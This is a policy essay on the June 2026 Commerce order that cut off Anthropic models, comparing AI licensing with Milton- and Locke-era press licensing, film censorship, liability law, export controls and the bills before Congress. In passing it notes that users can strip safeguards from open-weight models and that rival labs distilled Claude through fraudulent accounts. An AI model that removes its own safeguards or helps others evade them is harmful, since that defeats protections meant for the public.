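Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes its lawyer, who said the real issue was whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". She may be wrong about the evidence, since the NSA's reviewers presumably had some, but Legion never got to see or answer it. No ruling restrains the next Commerce Secretary who wants to do the same.

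### Arbitrary or retaliatory?

Six days after the order, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called the administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and unconstitutional at worst in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026). The charge of retaliation follows a dispute earlier in the year, when Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March, the president and the Secretary of War declared the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. EFF filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against those measures.

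Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in August. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the record that the government had submitted to justify the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic "slim". But in a narrower case about a different supply chain rule, a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon exclude Claude. Anthropic has asked that court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

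None of this proves that the June order was revenge. It came from a different department, Commerce, which lifted it within three weeks. Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer announced it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It looks worse that Commerce had no public explanation for singling out Anthropic on 12 June, when other companies' models could reportedly do the same things. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggested that the department could easily fix this by publishing an account of the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models were likely to face the same treatment.

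An official who gives no reasons cannot refute even a false charge of bad faith. In *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues more generally that the government's power to punish AI companies has so few clear limits that it endangers constitutionally protected expression.

### What Milton and Locke would have recognised

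Locke complained that a word like "offensive" gives a licenser no definite rule to follow. The export rule on military intelligence is much more definite, because it names a type of user and a set of countries. But the June order went far beyond the rule. It applied to Canadian programmers and to Britain's AI Security Institute, which lost access to the models while it was evaluating how dangerous they were. Locke might have added that a definite rule protects people only if somebody can hold the official to it.

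The exemption for trusted partners also has a precedent in the Act of 1662, which exempted the stationer John Streater by name. Commerce had a better reason, because its partners ran and defended critical infrastructure. But a company left off the list would have learned little about how to get on it from the phrase "certain trusted partners".

The NSA's reviewers know as much as anyone about breaking into computers, so Milton's prediction that licensers would be ignorant fits this case badly. His worry about who stood to gain from licensing applies better. The NSA had kept using Mythos while the administration opposed giving more civilians access to it, and an agency that spies on foreign networks may prefer that few other people can find the flaws it exploits. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but also builds its own models. Neither interest shows that the warnings were wrong. Many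 of the security experts who signed the open letter against the order also had an interest, because they wanted to use the models.

Eighteen days is a short wait for a licence, and writers in Milton's time might have been glad of it. But a model can lose its lead in months, so a delay that would hardly matter for a religious treatise can be expensive for a software company. Legion claimed in its complaint that ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact". That is probably an exaggeration, given how soon Legion got its tool back, but it could not have known when it sued that the wait would be short.

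The terms on which Anthropic got its models back would have troubled Milton more than the delay. He thought it disgraceful to make even a convicted author submit future writing to an examiner. No court had convicted Anthropic of anything, but it promised to work with the government on releasing its future models, and the department decides whether it has kept that promise. A company selling something with dangerous uses can reasonably owe the public more than a pamphleteer does. But it would be better for a law to set out what every such company owes than for one company to negotiate its obligations while its product is switched off.

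In one way the June order was much milder than the licensing of books. Milton feared that posterity would never learn what a licenser had deleted, whereas Fable came back intact. Commerce could act first and reconsider later because both models ran on Anthropic's servers. With an open-weight release, the official would have to decide before anyone downloaded the file, with less evidence about how people would use it. Anyone who distrusts officials has more reason to distrust them in that case, since they couldn't reverse a mistaken approval.

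If no official decides whether a leading AI model is safe to release, the decision stays with the handful of companies able to build one. By contrast, when English licensing ended, the decision about what to print passed to thousands of authors and printers, none of whom controlled very much. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), said AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Milton's doubts about licensers apply to these companies too. Their staff know the models better than any official, but the companies profit from releasing them and suffer only a small part of the harm if they are wrong.

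### Can a test replace the licenser's judgement?

Supporters of licensing can answer Locke that a model's capabilities can be tested objectively, whereas the offensiveness of a book depends on who is reading it. For example, one laboratory can test whether a model can take over a simulated company network, and a second can repeat the test. A statute could name the test and the score that a model must not exceed. A developer who thought a licensing official was wrong could then point to the result, and an official who misreported it would risk exposure.

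This is a good reply, and it would remove much of the discretion that Locke objected to. But somebody has to choose the test and the score. So far legislators have mostly started from the amount of computing a developer uses to train a model, because it is easy to count. In a June framework for governments, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, one of the bills now before Congress, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

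The bill's threshold is ten times Anthropic's. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered by Anthropic's proposal, if its developer was large enough, but not by the bill. Both thresholds are clear, but they measure the computing used in training rather than danger. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less computing, and says it may then make sense to add a threshold based on what models can do.

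Thresholds of that kind would bring back some of the judgement that numbers were supposed to remove, because different tests of the same capability can give conflicting results. OpenAI's o3 beat most experts on a set of virology questions, but in a laboratory trial, o3 and other models gave novices no clear advantage. An official could cite the first result to block o3 or the second to approve it. A regulator free to choose among a dozen tests after seeing the scores would have nearly as much freedom as a bishop licensing a manuscript, so the statute would have to fix the tests in advance. But new models can make a test obsolete within a year, so the regulator would also need a way to replace it.

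The tests can also miss real dangers. The laboratory trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the odds of success. An official who required firm proof of harm from a trial like that would approve most models that had such an effect, while requiring firm proof of safety would mean refusing many that had no such effect. Lawmakers have to choose which mistake they prefer, because experiments can't settle that question.

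Supporters of regulation admit that measurement is a weak point. Anthropic calls the discipline of evaluating models "young" and says that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act reproduced by Capitol Releases, the head of Fathom, which favours independent verifiers, says that AI "is hard to measure" and moves faster than any law can.

Better tests would not have ended the dispute in June either. The two sides seem to have agreed roughly on what Fable did when a user asked it to fix a program's flaws, but they disagreed about whether this mattered, given that other models could do it and that defenders needed it. Somebody has to weigh an attacker's gain against a defender's. Anthropic's framework uses the phrase "significant risk of catastrophic harm", which leaves room for that judgment, but less room than "offensive" does, because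 evidence can count against it. Nobody could show a bishop that a book did not offend him, but an official who called a model a catastrophic risk would have a hard time in court if the model had failed every test of biology and hacking.

There may also be too few people to run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) considers a proposal to make release depend on assessments, with a role for CAISI, the government's testing centre. It warns that this requirement would have force only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every new leading model. It also suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, the government could test models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. An overworked testing centre might put developers off with excuses, as Milton's licensers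 did with authors, or approve models it had barely looked at.

### Safeguards from the film censors

American courts have long experience of a similar problem, because several states used to license films. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved it, but prosecuted and convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It did not forbid states to license films. It ruled that a licensing system needs certain safeguards:

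- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must either issue a licence or go to court to stop the film. Any ban before the court rules can last only briefly and can only keep things as they are.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland's film licensing system had none of these safeguards. The board could refuse a film and leave the exhibitor to sue. In the only reported appeal that showed how long this took, the film's owners waited six months for a final ruling. The judges who sided with Daniel Bernstein in 1999 objected to the encryption rules for much the same reasons.

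If these safeguards had applied in June, Commerce would have had to take its evidence to a judge within days, perhaps in a closed hearing, and Anthropic could have answered it. But the export control statute exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of agency decisions. This is one reason Legion had to argue that the department had acted outside the statute altogether.

The safeguards do not transfer perfectly to models. A judge can watch a film in an evening, but might need weeks of expert evidence to understand what a model can do. When the censor must prove the case, doubtful films reach the public, but they do little harm. It is much harder to defend releasing an open-weight model in case of doubt if it might help someone start a pandemic. One solution would be to keep the deadlines and the judge but vary the other safeguards. A court could allow a longer hold on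 an open-weight release than on access through a developer's servers, because the government can still stop server access if allowing it turns out to be a mistake.

The Supreme Court wrote these safeguards for speech, and lawyers still disagree about whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections built in, whether or not the courts turn out to require them. A licensing law with deadlines and court review has a better chance of surviving if judges later decide that weights are speech. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's rulings have already left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. Vagle's approach also makes sense if weights turn out to be merely a tool,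 because deadlines and court review would restrain a spiteful official just as well.

### Tying the official's hands

Anthropic's framework applies similar ideas to AI in more detail and presents them as options that legislators can combine. Developers would test whether their models could help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, lead to a loss of human control, or automate research that could make any of these risks worse. They would publish summaries of the results, and an independent evaluator would review each developer's risk assessment and publish its own opinion.

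A government agency could then try to block a model, but one option would limit its grounds for doing so. It could act if the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the outcome, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's review found that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite its safeguards. It could not act on its own opinion of the danger. Under another option, the agency would have to sue to block a model, and an emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. The framework also suggests that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standard.

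A law with all these limits would have prevented most of what people objected to in June. Lutnick could not have acted on private warnings about one company's model unless an evaluator had found a problem or a report was missing, and a judge would soon have heard both sides. But if the developer and the evaluator both overlooked a danger that the NSA had seen, the limits would also leave the agency no ground for stopping the model. Much would depend on the evaluators, and Anthropic concedes that companies may shop around for a lenient one. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best of them to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

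Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the power of officials who might block its products. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says that a draft bill the company circulated to lawmakers, which leaked in October, was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the bill might even have made it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

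### The bills before Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating the most capable models. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ over who tests the models and how a release can be stopped.

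| Bill | Who would test models | How the government could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government could block a dangerous model, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

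The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing Milton attacked. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, and his news release, carried in part by Targeted News Service, describes it as "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and most dangerous AI. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. That could be an improvement on June, since a statute can set procedures that a confidential letter lacks. But an official could still stop a model by doing nothing, so the bill would need a deadline like the one in *Freedman* and a rule for what happens if the official misses it. A film could simply be shown at that point, but legislators might reasonably hesitate to allow the release of a model with dangerous biological capabilities just because a deadline had passed.

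The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Lori Trahan, would leave officials with less to decide, because competing outside verifiers would judge models under government oversight. Milton might have welcomed dividing this power among several organisations, having seen the bishops and then the presbyters try to keep all the power to license books. Without binding safety standards, though, two verifiers could judge similar models differently, and developers would have reason to prefer the more lenient one.

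The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power of the three. It would put official evaluators inside the companies, where they could test a model even before its developer used it internally. They would not have to rely on a rival's tip or the company's own account, though working for a long time alongside the people they inspect might make them too sympathetic. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary, whose office sent the June letter, would almost immediately get emergency power to halt a model. That power allows more discretion than any other part of the bill.

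The bill's sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, were still asking for comments on its text when they published an outline in November. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise due process, and Jacobs describes the emergency power as one to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Those words are narrower than "offensive", and a good test could help define them. Even so, Anthropic and the government could have argued for weeks about whether they described Fable. Requiring the Commerce Secretary to show the evidence to a judge within a few days would restrain a bad secretary more than any choice of wording, and it would take a good one very little time.

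## Is punishment after release enough, and would a licence stop the harm?

Even with a judge and a deadline, a licensing rule can stop a release before it has hurt anyone. Milton and Locke thought the courts could deal with a harmful book after it was published, and Milton called this the "timeliest" and most effective remedy. He also thought licensing would fail to keep bad books from circulating. If both claims are true of AI models, licensing is unnecessary, because the courts can deal with the harm after release, and useless, because dangerous models will get out anyway.

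Samuel Johnson, in his life of Milton (1779), rejected the claim that later punishment is enough, even for books. He said that punishing an author may crush him but promotes his book. He thought that leaving printing free because the law can punish writers later made no more sense than sleeping with the doors unbolted because the law can hang a thief. Bolting a door is little trouble, while Locke's fetters would stop a man from earning his living, so each writer chose an example that made prevention look as easy or as burdensome as his argument required. Neither example shows how well the courts would manage without a licence.

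### What later punishment depends on

Punishment after publication suited books partly because a book usually takes time to do harm. Readers have to agree with it and win over others before there are enough of them to start a riot or a schism, and they tend to attract attention as they do so. A magistrate who hears of a seditious pamphlet in March may still be able to arrest the printer before an uprising in June, and others have time to publish a reply.

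Downloaded weights may leave a court much less time to act. One person can use a model to attack computers on the day it is released, without persuading anyone. Making a virus would take longer, probably months, but the person making it would have good reason to keep it secret. The police could intervene during those months only if they already suspected someone, and the first public sign might be the outbreak.

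The authorities could also seize books. Liberty Fund's *Milton and Freedom of Speech* explains that from 1557 the sole right to print belonged to 97 London stationers and their successors. This put all legal printing in one city, where the Stationers' Company could search for books that infringed its privilege. Even when searchers missed some copies, the printer had to buy more paper, print the sheets again and risk another raid to replace the copies they seized.

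Seizing copies of a model's weights would achieve far less, because anyone with a surviving copy can make more. According to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, American export licensing has so far not covered open-weight models for much the same reason. A court order to add safeguards would not help much either, since, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, users can get round them.

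Finally, the courts need someone to hold responsible. This may be easier with model weights than with the anonymous printing that worried Locke, because a leading model nearly always comes from a named company with money a court can reach. But someone who posts an altered version can stay anonymous, and a developer abroad may be able to ignore an American judgment. Victims must also show that the developer broke a law. If no statute forbids the release, they may have to argue that the developer helped the attacker.

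### The publisher of a murder manual

American courts have let victims sue over published instructions, even when the publisher took no other part in the crime. In 1993 the contract killer James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that the boy had received for earlier injuries. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a manual from the small press Paladin, and had followed its advice on many points, from finding a client to making the murders look like a burglary. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting him.

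The two sides asked the trial judge to decide only whether the First Amendment barred the lawsuit. For that purpose, Paladin agreed that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. The judge dismissed the case, but in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) a federal appeals court reversed that decision and sent the case back for trial. It held that the First Amendment protects people who argue in the abstract for breaking the law, but not a publisher who sets out to help murderers by teaching them how to kill.

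This is close to Scanlon's distinction between giving people reasons to kill and giving them the means. The judges did not confine it to books, and cited *United States v. Mendelsohn* (1990), which upheld the convictions of men who had distributed a computer program for recording and analysing illegal bets. That court called the program "too instrumental in and intertwined with the performance of criminal activity" to keep First Amendment protection.

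Paladin's admission about its intentions makes the decision much less useful against an AI developer. The judges said the First Amendment might sometimes bar a suit based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse, since people who publish to large audiences could otherwise face an intolerable risk of being sued. They thought a jury could have inferred Paladin's intent even without the admission, partly because the author called *Hit Man* an instruction book on murder and urged readers to go through with it. A company that publishes a general-purpose model for programmers, on terms that forbid misuse, gives a jury no comparable evidence of intent. The decision would be more useful against somebody who removes a model's refusals and advertises the result to would-be poisoners.

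A legislature could go further and make developers pay for any harm they should have foreseen. Whether the First Amendment allows this may depend on whether weights are speech, which is unsettled.

The families' case was also slow. More than four years after the murders, they had won only the right to a trial. *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an account from the publishers' trade association IBPA, reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal and that Paladin's insurer then decided not to risk a jury trial. The case ended in a settlement. Paladin withdrew the book but could not take back the copies it had sold.

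### When the damage is more than the developer can pay

Even if the law made developers pay for all the harm their models caused, and courts always reached the right verdict, a developer might still take too little care, as an example with invented numbers shows.

If a developer worth $10 billion releases a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm (the damage multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion. But a court can't collect more than the developer has, so the most the developer can expect to pay is a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million, which is 1 per cent of the expected harm. The table compares this developer with a small publisher whose book might damage someone's reputation.

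| Invented figures | Small publisher | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the company is worth | $1 million | $10 billion |
| Damage if things go wrong | $500,000 | $1 trillion |
| Chance that they do | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm | $500 | $1 billion |
| Most the company can expect to pay | $500 | $10 million |

The publisher has as much reason to avoid the harm as the victim does, but the developer has less. If the developer could halve the risk by spending $100 million on further testing, expected harm would fall by $500 million, but its own expected payments would fall by only $5 million. A company that cared only about lawsuits would not do the testing. Economists call a defendant that can't pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof". Real companies also care about their reputations, and some of their staff would resign rather than take such a risk, but those motives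 would exist without the threat of a lawsuit.

Opponents of licensing can reply that whoever misuses the model deserves most of the blame and that the criminal law can punish them. Courts convicted both Perry and the man who hired him. Punishment may be enough for much computer crime, because a thief who wants to enjoy the money has reason to fear arrest. It is weak protection against someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives in a country that will not extradite them. Someone who runs a model at home also leaves no record with the developer, so the police may never learn who used it.

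A legislature could also require developers to carry insurance. If an insurer promised to pay up to $100 billion, the developer would have to pay for that cover in advance, and the expected payout in the example would rise to $100 million. That is still only a tenth of the expected harm, and no insurer is likely to cover the full $1 trillion. The United States requires operators of nuclear power stations to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund after a serious accident, but it also requires them to have a licence.

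Insurers with a lot to lose would also want to test a model before covering it. If insurance were compulsory, a developer refused by every insurer could not release its model, so it would in effect need an insurer's permission instead of an official's. That might still be an improvement, because a developer turned down by one insurer could try another.

The reply that worries me least in the laboratory and most in politics is that anybody can assert a small chance of disaster.

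Nobody has measured the one-in-a-thousand chance used in the example. If the true figure is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million, and a licensing office could easily cost more than it saved. Roger L'Estrange could have claimed that any religious pamphlet had a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting another civil war, and no printer could have proved him wrong. A government that relies on this sort of calculation needs evidence for the probability, such as trials of what people can do with the model, and there is still little such evidence in biology.

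The calculation also leaves out the model's benefits. A developer that gives its weights away collects only a small part of their value, just as it would pay for only a small part of the damage. If the model is worth $5 billion to hospitals and programmers, releasing it may be right despite an expected harm of $1 billion. The example is therefore a reason not to leave the decision to a developer who fears only lawsuits, but an official who considered only the possible disaster would also decide badly.

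### Milton's crows and the value of delay

Milton compared licensing books to shutting a park gate to keep crows in. Restricting dangerous models in one country has the same weakness, because developers elsewhere can still release them. Lawfare points out that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department's order in June. In *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, Schiffer (2026) expects that shutting down American open-weight work would mainly send users to Chinese models.

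Distillation also lets rivals copy some of a model's abilities before its developer publishes anything. Anthropic says three Chinese laboratories collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*).

Keeping a dangerous AI model from the public for a time can prevent harm because people often need time to repair software. Milton thought a temporary restriction was useless for bad books. The PHP flaws took about ten weeks to repair. If a licence keeps a model that finds such flaws from the public for six months while defenders use it, they can make many repairs of that kind and give website owners time to install them. Attackers eventually get the same model, but they find fewer flaws still open, so the licence prevents a good deal of harm even though the control eventually fails completely.

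Stout opposes export controls on models but accepts that they can give a country time, and says their value depends on how the country uses it. If nobody repairs anything in those six months, the licence only postpones the attacks. Defenders also need the model during the delay, so a licence that kept it from everyone would waste most of that time.

A licence can delay harm only until an equally capable model becomes freely available from somewhere else. On the British government's estimate, that is four to seven months for cyber capabilities, if the licence stops a leading developer from publishing its newest weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are already Chinese. Refusing a licence to an American model no better than those would not delay the harm.

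Four to seven months is long enough for many software repairs but too short to develop and deliver a vaccine. The delays also don't add up from one model to the next. If every model reaches the public six months late, each new danger arrives six months later than it would have, however long the policy lasts, so a country that needs five years to clean the air in its public buildings would gain only six months.

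Controls can also encourage the people they exclude to build their own substitutes. Stout cites research by Ernest Liu and colleagues on a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China. Imports of the controlled goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

### Holding back only the law-abiding

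In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants open models to go through the same safety reviews as closed ones, and those that fail to be banned. He considers an objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded the weights. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and child sexual abuse images even though some criminals still get them.

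Guns are a poor comparison because a smuggler has to obtain and carry each one, while a single smuggled copy of a model can supply everybody. The abuse images are closer, since they are also files that people can copy for free. Laws against them have not ended the trade, but they keep the images off ordinary websites and make them riskier to look for. However, nearly every government wants to suppress those images, while governments do not agree on whether to suppress open models.

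How much a partial ban achieves depends on whom it deters. Suppose that 100 people would misuse a model and a ban deters 90 of them. If all 100 were equally capable, the risk would fall by nine tenths, even for a disaster that one person could cause. But a ban probably deters the least skilled and least determined first. If only the remaining ten could have succeeded, the ban would prevent nothing, and every hospital and software company that obeyed it would go without the model. Just Security raises a related problem with export controls, which would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, but would do little about domestic misuse.

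### What a government can still control after release

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning places that most users have to pass through and that the law can reach. MacCarthy suggests two: platforms such as Hugging Face, where most people get weights, and companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the computers that many people run them on. American law can reach all of these companies, but MacCarthy concedes that it cannot easily reach offshore ones. He also wants the United States to seek China's cooperation on narrow dangers such as biological weapons.

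The second chokepoint works only for large models. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. A government could make it hard to rent enough computing power to run a banned large model, at least from companies that obey its laws. It could do very little about a small model on a laptop, and developers keep making small models more capable.

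American law may not allow some of these controls. Stout explains that freely published software generally falls outside the export rules, and that putting a foreign company on the export blacklist does not stop an American from downloading its model. A ban under the president's emergency economic powers would conflict with an exemption for informational materials, which courts relied on in 2020 when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok. Congress could change these statutes, but a new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

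Stout would rather rely on the companies that provide access to models through servers, because they can see who opens an account, how they pay and what they ask. This is sensible for closed models, and better security at these companies would also slow copying by rivals. It offers no protection once somebody runs downloaded weights at home. In biology, a government can still control some of the other things an attacker needs, for instance by requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders. But Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that American export controls meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk.

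One proposal would build a delay into open-weight release without banning it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* suggests protecting leading laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. Defenders would then know how long they had to prepare. A model that finds software flaws might pass after defenders had spent a few months fixing them. A model that could help someone start a pandemic should keep failing the evaluation until there was a defence against the disease, even if its scheduled release date had passed.
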